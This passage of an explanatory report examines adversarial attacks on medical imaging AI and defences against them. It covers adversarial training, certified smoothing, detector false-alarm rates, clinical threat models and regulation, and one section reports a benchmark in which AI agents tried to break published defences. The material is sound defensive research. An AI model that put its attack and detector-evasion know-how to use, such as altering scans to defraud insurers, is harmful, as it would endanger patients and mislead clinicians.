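Tests of distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of another, have also been undemanding. The survey describes RoS-KD, which combines several teacher networks, and lists only FGSM and PGD as its tests. Another group applied an older technique, defensive distillation, to outlining brain tumours and found that it protected better than adversarial training against FGSM. But Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation on everyday images in 2016, so a result against FGSM is little reason to trust it.

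Researchers still used a mix of attacks in 2025 and 2026. The ZACH-ViT comparison used FGSM and 10-step PGD, the malaria experiment used FGSM and 20-step PGD, and Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack. Detector-aware attacks are rarer. Of the medical detectors described earlier, only Medical Aegis was tested against one by its own designers. Ma's group, Li and Zhu, and Joel's group tested their detectors only against ordinary attacks, and the noise detector of October 2026 was also tested only against these.

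### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the worst version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

In practice, training alternates between the attacker's inner maximization and the defender's outer minimization. PGD perturbs the current batch of images, the network updates its weights to classify those images correctly, and PGD then perturbs the next batch using the new weights. The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because the old ones may no longer fool the updated network.

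According to Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training with 10-step PGD takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. In the survey's benchmark, each pass through the training images took about three to four times as long for classifiers and more than ten times as long for networks that outline organs or lesions.

TRADES, the version that Mouton and colleagues used, separates accuracy from stability:

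L_TRADES = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. PGD computes δ, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises a change in the model's answer under attack.

In an invented example, one network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% on the clean image and 40% under attack. Its cross-entropy is 0.11 and its divergence is 0.55. A second network gives 70% and 60%, for a cross-entropy of 0.36 and a divergence of 0.02. The first network has the lower loss under ordinary training. Under TRADES with β = 5, the value Mouton and colleagues chose, the second has the lower total loss, at 0.46 compared with 2.86. The defender accepts less confidence on clean images in return for a diagnosis that stays the same under attack.

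Mouton and colleagues trained with 10 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255, then ran AutoAttack at the same budget. The networks trained without attacks kept at most one correctly classified image per data set. The results for the adversarially trained networks were:

| Balanced accuracy | Classes | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 9 | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-ray) | 2 | 83.7% | 73.9% |
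| OCTMNIST (retinal scan) | 4 | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| OrganSMNIST (CT) | 11 | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 2 | 74.8% | 64.8% |

The lowest score, on PathMNIST, is among the more impressive, because guessing would give only 11% there, compared with 50% on BreastMNIST. The two-class results may be slightly too high, because the complete standard AutoAttack can't be run on two-class problems.

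Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points on PathMNIST, from 88.6%, and by 10 points on OCTMNIST, from 82.9%. A hospital using this defence would have the lower accuracy even if no one ever attacked.

Adversarial training partly makes up for its drawbacks when image quality drops. On test images with added noise, blur, compression and similar defects, it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OCTMNIST. It helped on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. However, Mouton and colleagues didn't train the ordinary networks on such defects, which would take less computation than adversarial training and might close much of the gap. They also used artificial defects and 32 × 32 images, so the benefit on scans from another hospital is unknown.

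Adversarial training doesn't affect clean performance the same way on every task. In the survey's benchmark, the standard method lowered clean accuracy from 71.3% to 58.8% on the two-class retinal task. On chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, it raised clean AUC from 71.0% to 73.6% when training perturbations were limited to four grey levels. The survey suggests that small perturbations work like extra training images because chest X-rays are so alike. The benchmark used only about 8,000 X-rays for training, so the benefit might disappear with the full collection.

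Larger networks seem to benefit more from this training. Under AutoAttack at eight grey levels, a wide 28-layer ResNet kept 41.5% accuracy on the four-grade retinal task, while the much smaller MobileNetV2 kept 24.2%. But with HAT, MobileNetV2 kept 27.5% and the larger ResNet-18 kept only 1.7%. The survey doesn't explain this reversal, and one of those training runs may have gone wrong.

Robustness carries over only partly to new image collections. The benchmark also includes an adversarially fine-tuned model that links chest X-rays with text, tested on three collections it hadn't seen. Under 20-step PGD, its AUC was about 69% on one collection but only 48% to 54% on the other two, which is about chance. An undefended model would probably score far below 50%, so the training helped, but the survey's conclusion that robustness "generalizes effectively" is too strong.

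### A vision-language model tested only with PGD

*SafeMed-R1*, from December 2025, applies adversarial training to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about medical images. The dataset has 88,995 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of imaging. The model first learns from example answers while PGD perturbs its input. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores its written reasoning and PGD is used to try to lower that score. One version skips the reinforcement learning and answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first.

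| Accuracy | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no medical fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answers | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, direct answers | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

The loss of less than 3 points on clean images is much smaller than on PathMNIST. But the attack may have been weak, because the original model in the first row had no defence and still kept 59.5% accuracy, whereas PGD usually reduces undefended classifiers to almost zero. The paper doesn't give the budget or the number of steps for this test. In training, PGD took only five steps, and the appendix describes it as perturbing the model's internal representation of the input instead of the pixels. A stronger attack might therefore reduce accuracy far below the reported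 84.5%.

*SafeMed-R1* also concludes that written reasoning makes the model more robust, but the difference is only about 2 points and could come from gradient masking. The model writes by choosing one word at a time, a step with no useful gradient, so the attack may have had more trouble influencing the final answer. The paper acknowledges that it tested only PGD on the image, not attacks on the reasoning process.

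### Guarantees instead of tests

A test can never rule out a better attack. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The most common method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation smaller than

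R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

This measure makes guarantees for large images weaker than they look. Suppose σ is a quarter of the brightness range and p is 90%, which gives R = 0.32. Changing all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level is a change of size 1.52, so the guarantee covers a uniform change of only about a fifth of a grey level. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the same R would cover about one and a half levels.

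The defender also has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 99.3%. That raises R to 0.62, or about 0.4 of a grey level. To certify a full grey level at this noise strength, about 12 billion copies would have to agree. Doubling the noise reduces that number to about 6,000, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of half the brightness range and could easily hide a small lesion.

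There is little published evidence for certified medical diagnosis. *SafeMed-R1* includes randomised smoothing in its design and gives the formula, but reports no certified accuracy and describes the method as too computationally demanding to scale to realistic medical workloads. MedRDF, a related defence in the survey, makes noisy copies of an image, cleans each one and takes a vote over the results. It also gives doctors a confidence score with the diagnosis. Its listed tests are BIM, PGD and CW, which test the vote in practice but don't certify its robustness.

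### Can AI agents do the testing?

Building an attack for every new defence takes expert time, which is one reason so few papers do it well. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received the paper describing a defence, along with its code, and had to produce images that fooled it. Their benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research and 24 from a teaching course, where the code is short and easy to read.

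In March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching examples but 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the teaching examples. Knowing how to attack a type of defence was evidently easier than applying the idea to disorganised research code. Even giving the agents the published paper that described how to break a defence didn't raise their success rate much.

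Those figures are a baseline from models now well over a year old and shouldn't be taken as a limit on current agents. The task also suits automation, because anyone can check the result by running the attacked images through the model. Carlini and colleagues add that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove the original defence is broken, because the benchmark may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings.

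Carlini and colleagues found 211 sufficiently different defence papers with public code, but after a few hours of work on each, they could get the defences from only 46 running. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. If nobody else can run a defence, neither a person nor an agent can test its published score by attacking it.

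## Could such an attack happen in a clinic, and would a detector help there?

Someone could carry out such an attack in a clinic, but there is no confirmed case, and most people able to do it would have easier ways to cause harm. The most plausible attacker is someone who submits images to get payment or approval and needs them to look genuine. A detector would be of little use for screening every scan, because if attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms will be false.

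### What the attacker needs

A white-box attacker needs the model's weights and a chance to alter the image before the model processes it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) defines a white-box attack more strictly, as one by someone who also knows the defences and has the training data.

Few people have both the model's weights and the patients' images. An engineer at the software company may have the weights but never handle a patient's scan, while a hospital technician handles scans but usually can't access the weights. The technician could compute the attack on a substitute model, but such attacks work less well when the two models differ in architecture or training data. They tend to work better if the product is built on a public model, because anyone can download a similar one.

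Altering the image may be the easier part of an attack. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, note that an attacker might do this before the model runs, either in a compromised image-processing system or as data moves between systems. According to Bortsova and colleagues, imaging systems have the most security problems of any connected medical devices, and DICOM, the standard format for medical images, predates these concerns.

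### Is any real case on record?

The known attacks on hospitals are much cruder. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organisations in 2025. It quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying that "no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically". He still believes such attacks have risen exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to check without published data.

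One website describes an adversarial attack on a hospital, but it shouldn't count as a real case without better evidence. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* says that someone added an invisible pattern to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays at a National Health Service trust in the East of England, and that the trust confirmed this in May 2026. The page is anonymous and names neither the trust nor the software company, and no regulator or news organisation appears to have reported the incident. The technical details also don't fit together well. The pattern supposedly made the model confident that sick patients were healthy, which should push its scores towards zero, but the attack was reportedly discovered because unusually many scores were in the middle of the range.

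The record is similar in computer security, where attackers have had longer to try. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes a collaboration between academics and companies that could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is still no known concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and considers simple blind changes to the data more practical. Neither paper is about medicine, and a successful invisible attack might never be discovered. But if gradient attacks attracted criminals, one would expect to see them in computer security first.

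### Easier ways to do harm

Sceptics argue that an intruder who can alter scans does not need gradient attacks. The same access might let the intruder delete scans, swap two patients' images or lock the archive for ransom. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes the general point that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* states that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry out these attacks in practice.

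Raff and colleagues add an argument about cost. Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images, so they pay off only if attacks are frequent or very damaging. If an attack always fools the ordinary model, never affects the robust one's accuracy, and does as much harm as any other error, the two models break even when

z = A · p,

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of images that are attacked, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of images are attacked, the robust model can afford to lose only 0.95 points.

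In the colon-tissue networks tested by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 12.5 percentage points and left 57.5% accuracy under attack. As a rough estimate, if 10 of every 100,000 images were attacked, the adversarially trained network would prevent about 6 errors and add about 12,500. The training would be justified only if an error caused by an attack were at least about 2,200 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

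The strongest reply to the sceptics is that some attackers don't have to break in. A clinic that sends photographs to an insurer has legitimate access to them, and Finlayson's group described why it might alter them instead of submitting another patient's. Ransomware would be useless to such a clinic. Raff and colleagues themselves expect more attacks on models that deal with outsiders, such as fraud detectors, than on models used only within an organisation. They also accept that a deliberate error can do far more damage than an accidental one.

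The clinic would still need a good enough substitute for the insurer's model. Getting one might be easier if an employee of the software company leaked the weights, or if the clinic could submit many images to the model and learn from its outputs.

Another reply is that the tests are useful even if nobody attacks. They show how much a model's output can change while the visible signs of disease stay the same, so a developer can look for such failures before selling the product. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't by itself justify giving up 12 points of accuracy.

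### What happens to a tiny change when someone saves the image

An attack computed in a research program must still work after the image is saved to a file. JPEG and BMP files normally store each colour value as an 8-bit whole number, and PNG files use 8 or 16 bits. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.3, an 8-bit file stores it as 120, which removes the change. A rise to 120.6 would be stored as 121.

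The same change of 0.3/255 is about five levels on a CT scanner's 12-bit scale, so it survives rounding. It may disappear if the hospital's software converts the scan to 8 bits for the model. Results for changes this small could therefore matter for a model that reads original CT data, but not for one that reads ordinary JPEGs.

Rounding weakens larger attacks but doesn't stop them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, found that it noticeably reduced the success of gradient attacks on everyday images. They recovered some of the loss by using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. Kurakin and colleagues had avoided the problem by changing pixels in whole grey levels. Rounding therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can change each pixel by one level or more, which is enough to fool most undefended networks.

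Resizing can weaken an attack more. Suppose the software shrinks a scan to a quarter of its width and height by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. If an attack has moved each pixel up or down by one level in no particular pattern, most of the changes within a block cancel, and the average typically moves by a quarter of a level. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can move all 16 pixels the same way, so that the average moves by a full level. The effect of an attack therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker knows how the clinic prepares its images.

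Compression is a less reliable safeguard than one might expect. Pal and colleagues tried JPEG compression and smoothing on a network that detects 15 findings in chest X-rays. PGD cut the network's AUC from 80% to 50%. Compression raised it to 53% and smoothing to 51%, while adversarial training raised it to 60%. However, their PGD images show visible noise, so the perturbations were probably much larger than one grey level. Compression would weaken a fainter attack more, as it did in the stress test for Medical Aegis.

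Ordinary image handling can also cause errors without an attacker. Hospitals can hide patient details or proof of authenticity in an image as a digital watermark. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, added such watermarks to X-rays, brain MRI and CT scans and tested three networks. Accuracy fell most on COVID-19 CT scans, by almost 50%. Even the weakest watermark lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on those scans by 12.2%.

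These are worst cases, because Apostolidis and Papakostas tried many positions for each watermark and reported the most damaging. On the X-rays and MRI scans, the two larger networks lost much accuracy only when the watermarks became visible. Still, watermarks added for security can make the diagnosis less accurate, which is a reason to test a model on images prepared exactly as the clinic prepares them. A detector needs the same test, since it might mistake a watermark for an attack.

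### What radiologists notice

A radiologist can't see a change of one grey level, but the X-ray still shows the same lungs. Anyone who reads it independently should therefore reach the same diagnosis as before and notice that the model disagrees. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, regard this as a weakness of attacks that add pixel noise, and they tested a different kind of attack that changes what the image shows.

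Researchers trained generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones. Of 363 images that a diagnostic network had classified correctly, 251 (69.1%) were classified differently after editing. Removing cancerous tissue changed the result in 42 of 44 images, and inserting it changed the result in 209 of 319.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them edited, and judged whether each was real. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and edited images side by side and repeated the test with new images.

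| Years in breast imaging | Edited images spotted, before → after | Real images recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Training clearly helped only the specialist with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years caught more fakes afterwards but also rejected more real images, which suggests that they had become more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart. Zhou and colleagues did not ask for diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show how often the edited images would have misled the specialists about cancer. The images probably would have misled some specialists, because a mammogram with its tumour removed looks healthy. In that case the network's answer matches the image it received, and the error comes from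 the edit.

In an August 2026 study, Pal and colleagues looked for an attack between these two kinds. Their method adds noise to an X-ray, then uses an image generator, guided by a short text prompt, to remove the noise. Gradient steps adjust the prompt's encoding until the reconstructed X-ray fools the classifier. The method doesn't apply gradients directly to the pixels or limit how much each pixel can change.

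A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the reconstructed X-rays in a test on a single condition, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but for only 73.8% in a test with many diseases. In the remaining quarter, the attack apparently changed the visible signs of disease, so a different answer from the classifier wasn't necessarily wrong. The figures seem to come from one clinician, and Pal and colleagues say the assessment needs more radiologists.

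They also conclude that their attack is stronger than PGD, but the comparison is doubtful. In the atelectasis test, PGD lowered a ResNet's AUC only from 75.6% to 74.5%, although white-box PGD normally destroys an undefended network's accuracy. The diffusion attack lowered the AUC to 56.5%. Some of that drop may come from the reconstruction itself, which the published results can't rule out because they don't include X-rays that went through the generator with an ordinary prompt.

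Neither experiment tested a plain gradient attack on human readers. Together, they suggest that a human check works best when the radiologist reads the image before seeing the model's answer. It helps much less if the radiologist only judges whether the image looks genuine, and not at all if the model's output automatically triggers a payment.

### How many alarms would be real?

The usefulness of a detector depends heavily on how common attacks are. If p is the share of scans that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged scans that are real attacks is

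p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose one scan in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 3% of clean scans. The detector's rates here are close to the averages reported for the noise detector of October 2026. Out of a million scans, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacked scans and wrongly flag 29,997 of the 999,900 clean ones. About one in 317 flagged scans would be a real attack.

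If one scan in 10,000 were an attack, a hospital that takes 500 scans a day would get one real attack every 20 days and 15 false alarms every day. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption and may be far too high, since there are no confirmed attacks.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean scan in 10,500. The experiments were too small to show that any detector is that good. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean scans, its true false alarm rate could still be 0.3%, and then only about 3% of its alarms would be real. An AUC near 100% also doesn't show how a detector performs at such a low false alarm rate.

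Alarms are much more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If an insurer audits a clinic where one image in ten has been altered, 78% of the same detector's alarms are correct. False alarms also do less harm if a person then reads the flagged image in the normal way. A detector therefore makes more sense for fraud audits and automatic approvals than as an alarm on every scanner. This assumes the fraudster hasn't adapted the attack to the detector, but someone who repeatedly submits images has a motive and an opportunity to learn what gets through.

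The digital fingerprint that Finlayson's group proposed avoids most of these problems because it works no matter how the attacker computed the change and adds no errors to the diagnosis. It fails if someone alters the image before the fingerprint is stored, and the hospital needs a new fingerprint after every legitimate conversion. But it does detect an intruder's changes to stored scans, where a detector's false alarms are hardest to justify.

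### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

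In its cybersecurity guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of connected devices to analyse likely threats and test their defences before sale. In January 2025 the agency added a draft for AI products, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification, among the threats to consider. Neither the draft nor Article 15 requires testing against a particular attack, so a company could presumably report good results against FGSM alone.
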